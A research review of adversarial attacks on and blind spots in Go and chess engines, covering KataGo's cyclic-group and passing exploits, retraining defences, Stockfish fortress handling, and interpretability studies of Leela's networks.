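A Go game ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules used for computer games, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. The opponent's stones that humans would have removed as dead therefore kept KataGo from scoring most of its territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, but one more pass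 would end the game with KataGo losing by 86.

Lan and colleagues did not accept these games as real defeats, because KataGo would have won under the way people normally score. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was set to use them. Its value output was wrong under those rules. Still, this failure is weaker evidence about whether KataGo understands Go than the loss of a group would be.

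The attack also depended on KataGo doing little or no search. Two passes in a row end the game, so even a short search can reveal that passing loses. The adversary won 88% of games against KataGo with eight visits when it modelled KataGo's search accurately, but 8% at 16 visits and none at 32. Without search, an earlier KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed when that would win.

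The researchers then barred KataGo from passing unless its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary lost every game against this version. The new rule created a small weakness, however. In some standoffs, the player who moves first loses stones, so it is better to pass, and another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

### The cyclic attack

After the passing trick was blocked, a new adversary learned to exploit KataGo's overconfidence about looped groups. The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits per move.

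| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search), passing blocked | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, passing blocked | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, ordinary version | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, ordinary version | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, ordinary version | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman beyond 128 visits. At ten million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, but a human professional would expect to win almost none of those games.

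Training the adversary took at most about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Much of that went to KataGo's long searches late in the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, and its network had six blocks, compared with KataGo's 40.

A typical game looks hopeless for the adversary. In one that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began building a small, apparently dead group in one quarter of the board, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded those surrounding stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved them with moves that a near-beginner might find. In many games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

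Midway through training, the adversary attacked large groups with few liberties, most of which formed no loop. This resembles the failure that Leela Zero's volunteers had reported years earlier. The adversary won almost no games this way against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It later attacked looped groups, and towards the end of training it learned to set traps in which more moves passed between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture. The attack needs enough room to form the loop, and it won on boards of 12 by 12 and larger.

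People can beat the adversary easily. A novice on the research team won both games against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17-kyu, the level of a beginner. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A program that was stronger than KataGo overall would also beat beginners, so the adversary's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

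Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

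The adversary itself did much worse against engines it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. Its search still used KataGo to predict replies, so it kept mispredicting these opponents' moves, whereas Pelrine could adapt. The low win rates are therefore stronger evidence of the adversary's limits than of the other engines' safety.

### Whether search removes the error

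KataGo won more often with more visits. A stronger search may judge looped groups better, or it may just avoid making them. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten, so more search did improve its judgment of positions already on the board.

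Later training made the traps harder for KataGo to find. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the stronger adversary while using a million visits per move. Given a billion visits for each position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average only 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape. KataGo can read much longer sequences, so a simple horizon effect seems unlikely. It probably spends its visits elsewhere because its evaluator rates the group as safe, much as Leela Zero neglected the escape from a broken ladder.

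The measured win rates may also understate the weakness. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of those losses, it had first reached a winning position. When the researchers made it simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy, it found a winning move in all five.

### Expert and automated finds compared

Players usually described single games or positions, so most of their discoveries have no win rate. Automated tests produce many more numbers, but a percentage of the positions or games searched isn't the probability of beating the engine. Looped groups belong to both the human and the automated history, because Wu had tested them by hand before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary.

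| Failure | Who or what found it | Does it arise in play? | How often does it win? | Does more search cure it? | Do other engines share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked chess positions | Masters playing Rybka | Yes, from the normal start | Several draws and a win by Nakamura; no rate | Unclear, as the games were fast | Common in engines of that time |
| Chess fortresses | Endgame experts and programmers | Yes, occasionally | It saves draws; no rate | Partly, depending on the engine | Yes |
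| Penrose's position | Penrose | No | Not applicable | Hardly, with three bishops | Yes |
| Ladders | Go players and developers | Yes | No rate | Often, but some searches go wrong | Leela Zero and ELF |
| Large Go groups | Leela Zero's volunteers | Yes | No rate | Not with 10,000 playouts in one game | Similar reports for Zen and Crazy Stone |
| Looped Go groups | Wu, then a trained adversary | Rarely, unless an opponent aims for it | 95.7% at 4,096 visits; 72% at ten million | Partly; five positions stayed wrong at a billion visits | Yes, at least four others |
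| Passing too early | Trained adversary | Yes, under computer scoring | 99.9% without search | Yes, with 32 visits | Tested only on KataGo |
| Mistakes in small chess endings | Tablebase comparison | Possible; frequency not measured | Not measured | Almost entirely with four pieces or fewer | Leela and Stockfish |
| Half-point Go endings | Exact solver | Mostly composed | KataGo lost 9.2% of won games in one set | Not reliably | Tested only on KataGo |
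| Useless added stones | Program by Lan and colleagues | No known way to bring it about | Not applicable | Partly; failures in over half the games at 50 playouts | Yes, all four tested |
| Contradictory chess scores | Checks by Fluri and colleagues | Yes, in some master games | Not measured | Slowly | Leela and Stockfish |

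## Repairs by hand-written features and added training positions

A repair can help show what an engine had failed to learn. A network trained on a few examples of an error has probably learned a general rule if it also stops making the error in positions that look quite different, but probably not if it stops only in positions similar to the examples. Some repairs don't test this, because ordinary code works out the answer and supplies it to the network.

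### Answers computed by ordinary code

KataGo's ladder and liberty inputs are repairs by hand-written features. For each position that the search evaluates, ordinary code works out the ladders, marks the stones involved, and marks the groups with one, two or three liberties. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network receives 22 yes-or-no values for every point on the board, including the colour of any stone there and the most recent moves. It also receives 19 numbers that describe the whole position, such as which rules apply.

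Wang and colleagues credit hand-written features and added training positions with protecting KataGo from weaknesses known in earlier engines. With its ladder input, KataGo quickly solved the position that Leela Zero's network 266 got wrong. This doesn't show that KataGo's network could learn to read ladders, because the input meant it never had to. Leela Zero provides better evidence that a network can learn this, since its networks had no ladder input and some of the later ones still learned to recognise many ladder breakers.

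A hand-written input also covers only the problem its programmer had in mind. KataGo's inputs mark a group's liberties only up to three, and even a full count wouldn't determine whether a looped group lives.

Chess programmers design inputs by hand too. The network in Stockfish 18 has "Threat Inputs" that represent more directly which pieces are under attack. Pieces attack one another in almost every position, so an input like this can improve play throughout a game, whereas a fortress detector would matter in very few games.

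### Why Stockfish has no fortress detector

Stockfish's developers decide on most changes by playing games. The modified version plays the current one, first at a short time limit and then at a longer one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* asks for the same two tests when someone proposes a new neural network. Each test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains two points on a scale similar to Elo. As the results come in, the testing program computes

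$$\Lambda=\ln\frac{P(\text{results}\mid\text{gain of two points})}{P(\text{results}\mid\text{no gain})}$$

The change passes if Λ reaches 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19, and fails if Λ falls to −2.94. At the passing threshold, the results are 19 times as probable with a two-point gain as with no gain.

Small gains take many games to confirm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251201-1635* (2025) records a minor search change that passed the longer test after 207,690 games, with 53,187 wins and 52,520 losses. That is a gain of about one Elo point.

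Suppose a fortress detector saved half a point in one game out of every thousand and took no time to run. It would raise Stockfish's average score against the old version from 50% to 50.05%, or about a third of an Elo point. The test would probably reject it even though it did no harm. If the detector also slowed the search slightly, Stockfish could easily lose more points than it gained.

The developers accept an easier test only for some changes. This test checks only that a change doesn't make the engine weaker. In May 2026 they withdrew a change that had passed it at the longer time limit. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026), the change altered the code meaningfully and so "would have needed gainer bounds", meaning a test for a gain in strength.

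Changes aimed at fortresses have still passed when they improved play more generally. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200610-1107* (2020) describes one from June 2020 that directly reduced the score when the pieces only moved back and forth. Two others date from when Stockfish switched between hand-written rules and a neural network. The rules were faster, but they misjudged some fortresses badly. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes a change that made Stockfish rely more on the network as moves without a capture or pawn move accumulated.

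A later change made this switch happen sooner. It passed a long test of 73,616 games, with 2,326 wins, 2,143 losses and 94% draws. According to Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, the change was meant to spend less time on fortress lines and more on critical ones. This could make Stockfish stronger without identifying any particular fortress.

### Engines that try to detect fortresses

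In *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov proposed a rule for chess programmers and enthusiasts who care more about a correct verdict than about a few Elo points. An engine should call an endgame drawn if it is more than three pawns ahead but its score has risen by no more than half a pawn in the last ten moves. The rule would apply only when less than a quarter of the non-pawn material remains, because a breakthrough is harder to miss with so few pieces. Tsvetkov expected the rule to gain no Elo and perhaps lose half a point. A similar but broader change to Stockfish had already failed its test.

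The rule would also cause errors. Rybka 2.1c's score stayed flat in the elementary win with king and rook against a lone king, so the rule could make an engine like this score that win as a draw. Tsvetkov also doubted one of the positions he had composed to illustrate the rule, after noticing that the attacking queen could break in.

Another forum member, H. G. Muller, thought that ten moves of search were unnecessary. He suggested that an evaluator could look for simple signs, such as a trapped king or long chains of blocked pawns, and then examine the position more closely. He argued that no search trick could replace such knowledge. His method may well work for common types of fortress, but it faces Albillo's old objection that there are too many types to program one by one.

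Crystal, the modified Stockfish that did well on several sets of hard positions, relies mainly on search. Joseph Ellis first published it in August 2019, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Crystal*. When a line only repeats itself, Crystal extends it until it reaches a definite result, and also adjusts the evaluator's score. It does this fully along the line it currently rates best, but only at shallow depths elsewhere, to save time.

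Ellis's code works well on a position from one of Stockfish's games against itself, where White has a queen against a rook and a bishop but can't break through. In 2010 Stockfish scored the position at +4 for White. An engine that included Ellis's code still scored it at more than +3 at depth 9, but gave 0.00 from depth 15 onwards, which it reached after a fifth of a second.

Zulli, in *Funny fortress position*, objected that this doesn't help much if the fortress appears only at the end of a line from the middlegame. The search stops there, and if the evaluator gives +5, the engine won't play for the draw. Ellis replied that Crystal also extends such lines, but acknowledged the limits on depth. A program can therefore confirm a fortress already on the board but fail to plan one, as Albillo warned in 1998.

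The repairs seem to reduce playing strength only slightly, although the evidence is rough. Pohl found in *SPCC* that Crystal 7 was somewhat weaker than Stockfish 16. On Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List* (2023), Crystal 5 had 3684 points and Stockfish 15 had 3700. Stockfish 15 had only 3686 on the same list when it ran as a Windows program on a Mac, so a gap of 16 points may mean very little. Stockfish 16 was 83 points ahead of Crystal 5, but it was a newer engine.

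None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the fortress code, because Crystal also discards fewer moves than Stockfish. In *Crystal Update*, Ellis (posting as jhellis3, 2020) reported no apparent loss of strength from a set of changes that included a small adjustment to the fortress code. That test doesn't measure how much strength, if any, Crystal loses by having the code at all.

### The Flying Dagger

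KataGo's developers have also repaired weaknesses by changing what the network trains on. They start about 14% of its self-play games from chosen positions that rarely come up otherwise. Some come from Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed.

The transformer engine that FAR AI trained provides an accidental test of this repair. Tseng and colleagues trained it much as KataGo is trained, but without the chosen positions. The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early advantage and won. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the engine won. It also beat another professional, Yilun Yang.

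One lost game is weak evidence, but it suggests that a strong engine can have this weakness again if nobody supplies the examples. The loss doesn't show that the engine lacked a concept. The Flying Dagger is a collection of specific moves, so the repair should teach the engine those moves.

### Retraining KataGo on looped groups

Looped groups are a better test because a person can apply the same reasoning to all of them. In mid-December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

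The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) when KataGo played without search and none of 50 when KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about half as much training as the original attack had taken. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and seven of 40 (17.5%) with 100,000. It still won by capturing looped groups, but in a slightly different way.

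Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. The table gives the adversaries' win rates for different numbers of visits by the engine under attack. The last column compares the adversary's total training with the engine's. A dash marks a setting with no result.

| Engine under attack | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's training |
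|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop with a fixed interior | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Final adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | New loop attack, many stones in atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | New loop attack, opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
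| Transformer | Original adversary | 2.5% | – | – | 393% |
| Transformer | Adversary trained against it | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The researchers estimate that both KataGo networks are superhuman with only 64 visits. The December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much training since the loops were added as the May 2023 network. It still lost to an adversary that built nearly the same group inside the loop every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary used such a narrow method because retraining had left fewer ways to attack.

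In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong loop and won 75% of games at the same setting. This adversary took only 293 GPU-days of extra training and was still improving when they stopped.

The larger loop also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, so KataGo had this weakness before Wu added the latest positions. Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the first cyclic attack by hand, beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger loop. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack with the fixed interior, although KataGo used only 512 visits.

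The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. That same month, the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which they did not attack. The win rates of their attacks therefore don't show how vulnerable KataGo is at the end of 2026.

### The gift attack

One adversary learned to lure KataGo into giving away two stones, a weakness unrelated to loops. The researchers had started it from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, so that it would explore more widely.

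After the adversary captures some of KataGo's stones, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. That input can't mark the recapture until the adversary has taken the two stones, two plies after KataGo decides to play the gift. A short search should find the problem, but only if it follows the right moves. The input doesn't fully explain why KataGo plays the gift, since the gift would have gained it nothing even without the rule.

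The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its success fell sharply beyond about 1,000. Pelrine could copy it against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the attack works only when KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find what follows.

Wu found that older networks misjudged these positions too. After he added examples to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. The repair worked against that adversary, but the researchers didn't train a new one to look for other versions of the gift.

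### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

When positions are added only after each published attack, the network trains against old methods for long periods, so Tseng and colleagues tried a faster cycle. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary, trained the network to resist the adversary, and then trained the adversary against the improved network. They repeated this cycle nine times.

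In each defensive round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Using 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against that adversary. It also kept its defences against the earlier adversaries, whose games remained in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversaries' strategies are otherwise very weak.

Every adversary in the series attacked a looped group. Some placed a large group inside the loop and others a small one, and a few relied on kos, local fights in which the players can take turns capturing single stones. The network learned to stop each version and then lost to the next, though these differences hardly matter to a person. Even an amateur can defend by capturing the group inside the loop before the loop is captured.

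The researchers also trained two new adversaries outside the cycle. At 512 visits, they won 81% and 91% of games. One made KataGo's loop depend on pairs of stones that are normally safe to leave unconnected. When the adversary threatened to separate a pair, KataGo connected it, which filled the looped group's last safe liberty. KataGo could have captured one of several stones in atari instead.

Search worked much better against these two attacks, reducing their win rates to 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, whereas the final adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The two new adversaries failed at high visit counts, but training dynamics are hard to predict, so a similar attack might still work there.

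The retraining also weakened the network in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the one it started from and lost 66% of the games between them. Most of the computation went into finding attacks, with 5,114 GPU-days spent training the nine adversaries and 282 on the defensive rounds.

### A different kind of network

Both types of retraining kept KataGo's convolutional network. The transformer experiment replaced that network with one trained from scratch, but still used self-play and the same hand-written inputs. The researchers estimate that the transformer engine was superhuman at 65,536 visits, yet at that setting it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. The adversary's share in the table exceeds 100% because the transformer engine had much less training than KataGo.

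The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although neither had trained against the other. Even this low rate is higher than ordinary play should produce against such a strong engine, because the adversary loses to human amateurs.

A position on an 11-by-11 board shows the error more directly. Black is winning, but in ten trials with 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, that estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The short distances on this board make it unlikely that the network failed because information couldn't travel far enough.

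More search corrected this error. At 2,048 visits, the transformer gave White only a 6.5% chance in the original position. Yet the weakness to the original adversary appeared early in training and persisted as the engine became stronger. A small convolutional network trained for comparison had the same problem, so self-play is a more likely cause than either design. The experiment doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to judge loops correctly.

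### A missing concept or a growing range

Even after these repairs, KataGo may still lack the concept of a looped group and have learned only to recognise particular attacks. The strongest evidence for this is that making the loop longer or altering the group inside it was enough to make the attack work again on retrained networks, though neither change affects how a person judges the position.

The win rates also don't show the problem steadily disappearing. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the best attacks won 47% of games in the first test after retraining, then 65%, then 75%. The last attack also needed the least extra training. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the attackers improved their settings and KataGo's network design changed, but a network that had learned the general rule should have been much harder to beat.

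Retraining may instead have taught the networks something that generalises, but only to some positions. They beat the original adversary in complete games that differed from the supplied positions, so they had done more than memorise those examples. More varied training may also have extended their defences. The final adversary from the nine rounds won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits without having trained against it, while the adversary trained against that KataGo network won only 5% against the network from the nine rounds.

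The second reading fits these results better, as long as learning part of the range doesn't count as learning the rule. A network that had learned nothing general about loops should not have resisted attacks from another training run so well. But this network's judgement still depended on details that don't affect a correct count.

It is harder to say how much of the range of looped groups the network had learned to judge. An adversary searches for the cases that a network gets wrong and steers every game towards them, so a network could judge nearly all looped groups correctly and still lose most of its games. To measure this, researchers would need many looped positions chosen without reference to the network's errors, each paired with a nearly identical control position. They would also need to keep some kinds of loop out of the network's training.

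## When a blind spot shows a missing concept

When an engine gives a winning score to an obvious fortress, its evaluator may lack the concept of a fortress. The argument for this has three premises: the engine misjudges a recognisable class of positions; anyone who had the relevant concept would judge them correctly; and short search, unfamiliar positions and a different training goal don't explain the error.

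### From the engine to its evaluator

The argument infers what an engine's evaluator lacks from the engine's mistakes, but search can hide a gap in the evaluator. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give a position where White sacrifices the queen on g8 and then mates with a knight move to f7. Leela's policy gave 61% to playing the knight move at once and only 16% to the sacrifice. A search of just 15 positions found the mate, so nobody watching the engine play would have noticed the policy's wrong preference.

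The evaluator's two outputs can also disagree. Zhou and Riis use a pawn ending in which the first player to run out of safe pawn moves loses. Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value output was right about both, giving White a 90.3% chance after the winning move and 18.4% after the losing one. Testing only the policy would therefore suggest a gap that doesn't appear in the value output.

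### What a person with the concept would do

Publishing a position as a puzzle tells people that there is something to find, a hint that engines don't get. The Penrose Institute, for example, told its readers to keep White from losing. Petrosian had no such hint when he took Hazai's queen and let Black build a fortress. A fair comparison between people and engines would use people who don't know which positions are special.

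People can also have a concept and still misapply it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a common rule that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule fails for a two-headed dragon, the looped group that lives with two apparently false eyes, and Wu says this fools people at first too. These people have a concept of an eye that works for ordinary groups, but they haven't yet extended it to loops.

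According to Wu, the main difference is that people usually understand the exception after a few examples, while a network needs a great many. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong, but it still fails on some combinations. The comparison isn't quite even, because a person can be told the reason and the network only gets more games.

### Training goals and unfamiliar positions

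Developers build engines to win games, not to give accurate scores in unusual positions. Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. A champion can steer games towards positions it plays well without ever learning to play the others well.

They illustrate this with Nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there is one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two. After that, every move removes a single counter, so neither player has a real choice. A program can memorise the first move and always win. But if the heap of two is still there later in the game, the right move is to take one counter from it when 37 single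 counters remain, and both when 38 remain. A program that always starts by taking the heap of two is unlikely to learn this.

Strong programs in other games have also fallen short of perfect play. Husna and Müller cite a study that used a database of perfect play to test two top programs for awari, a board game played with seeds. The programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, though people had assumed they were almost perfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studies the same gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four, which is also solved.

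Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a composed Go problem that modern programs all failed. Self-play makes a program very good at ordinary games, but it may not have prepared the programs for such a position. KataGo's developer therefore tried training it on this one problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors.

Unfamiliarity is harder to separate from a missing concept, because concepts are largely for handling unfamiliar cases. AlphaZero solved few of Penrose's positions unless it had trained on close variants, and the unfamiliarity of the others does little to rule out a missing concept. But a board with three dark-squared bishops might cause a network to err for reasons unrelated to fortresses. If strangeness alone causes the error, the network should also fail on equally strange boards where the concept makes no difference.

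### A game with a known rule

The argument for a missing concept is stronger in ordinary Nim, because a simple rule gives the winner of every position. The player to move loses if the heap sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, sum to zero in every column. For example, heaps of 1, 4 and 5 are 001, 100 and 101 in binary. Each column has an even number of ones, so it sums to zero and the player to move loses.

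Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim boards of different sizes. It learned to play well on small boards. On larger ones, it did no better than guessing, either at finding good moves with its policy output or at predicting the winner with its value output. The program could handle fewer than ten heaps, whereas Zhou and Riis would have expected a capable method to handle more than 50.

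A different training goal can't easily explain this, since winning depends directly on the rule. The researchers think the main obstacle is parity, or whether a number is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Partial information is useless for working out parity, so if one heap is hidden, the others may give no information about who is winning.

Rough rules work better for a network in chess and Go than in Nim. With one corner of a Go board hidden, for example, a player can usually still make a good guess about who is ahead. The Nim program fails on large boards in general, whereas KataGo judges nearly all groups correctly and fails on a few rare shapes. Whatever KataGo has learned about living groups agrees with the human concept almost everywhere.

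### Three interpretations

Wu thinks networks rely on rules of thumb, as in Leela Zero's miscounted liberties. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, he calls these "heuristics on top of heuristics" and says there are too many rare cases for training to correct them all. In the Go Magic interview, he gives the example of capturing races, which vary in how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share liberties, how large their eyes are, whether a ko is involved, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once.

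Others see an ordinary failure on unfamiliar data. In the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*, which its author later renamed *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter pointed out that the same altered pictures tend to fool separately trained image-recognition networks, so Go networks might share weaknesses for similar reasons. Another thought that KataGo had learned a flawed approximation of the idea that a group with two eyes is alive.

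These two explanations are compatible, because a network that relies on approximate rules will fail where the data no longer resembles the cases those rules fit. They differ mainly on whether to call the result a missing concept, which depends on how far the approximation extends.

A third view is that the gap exists but hardly matters. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position where White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything, and Black draws by moving only the king. Stockfish misjudges the position but would still easily beat any human in a game. This is a good argument about overall strength, and it fits the developers' decision not to add a fortress detector. It is weaker when an opponent can steer the game toward the gap, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

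### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that had learned only rules of thumb about the current position should not need to represent future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela's network represents them when it runs without any outside search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker Leela network could not.

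In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved. The researchers used activation patching, as Du did in 2023 to find Leela Zero's ladder-breaker channel. They copied the network's numbers for one square at one layer from a slightly altered position into its run on the original position.

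At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square of White's second move had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square of the first move and the altered square, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Setting one number there to zero had a larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. They also trained a simple classifier to predict White's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

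This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. But the researchers chose hard puzzles that the network solves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, or what goes wrong when it fails. In 83% of the puzzles, Black's reply lands on the square White just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Looking two plies ahead is also a different skill from judging a fortress, where no single move settles the result.

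*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh ply, which seems to be near the limit. The results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The part that Jenner and colleagues had identified was important when Black captured on the square White had just moved to, but mattered less elsewhere. The network had therefore learned a procedure that works over a range of positions but that it applies unevenly.

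### Solutions that the network discards

A network that gives a wrong answer may still have worked out the right one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

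When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found similar signs of look-ahead. Their classifier could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 97% of cases, the value output also rated the position after the correct move above the one after the policy's move.

The late layers seemed to favour safe play. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general preference for aggressive moves, which tend to be the right answers in puzzles.

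Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training goal could explain the errors. They ran the puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the policy to prefer that move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and the network may have applied a pattern that usually works to positions where it doesn't. With enough search, the full engine still found the solutions.

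Nobody has shown that anything similar happens with fortresses or looped groups. But the experiment gives a reason to look inside the network before concluding that it lacks a concept.

### Chess positions unlike the training data

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested whether a network can apply what it has learned to new kinds of positions. They removed every position that requires a promoted piece, such as a third queen or a second bishop on the same colour of square, then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves in about 525 million positions. The network used no search, and nothing forced it to choose legal moves.

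| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

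What the network had learned about how pieces move carried over well. The network also did nearly as well on unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones. Puzzles give the fairest comparison of move quality because they normally have only one good answer. Disagreement with Stockfish is weaker evidence of a bad move when several moves are good, as in a starting position or with a large material advantage.

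In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960 (Fischer Random), a variant with shuffled starting pieces. Against people and programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571.

The study measures legal moves, agreement with Stockfish and playing strength, but not position scores, which matter for the kind of blind spot that Penrose's position exposes. A network can learn that a bishop always stays on squares of one colour without inferring that three dark-squared bishops can never attack a pawn on a light square.

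In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a similar but stronger network. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six ideas, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The researchers trained classifiers to detect these ideas from the network's internal numbers in ordinary chess positions, then tested the classifiers on the Chess960 positions.

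They report that recognition fell by 10 to 20%, but their detailed results show smaller drops. Across six ideas and three types of classifier, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Even relative to the original accuracy, the largest drop was 15%. With one classifier, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, but only from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

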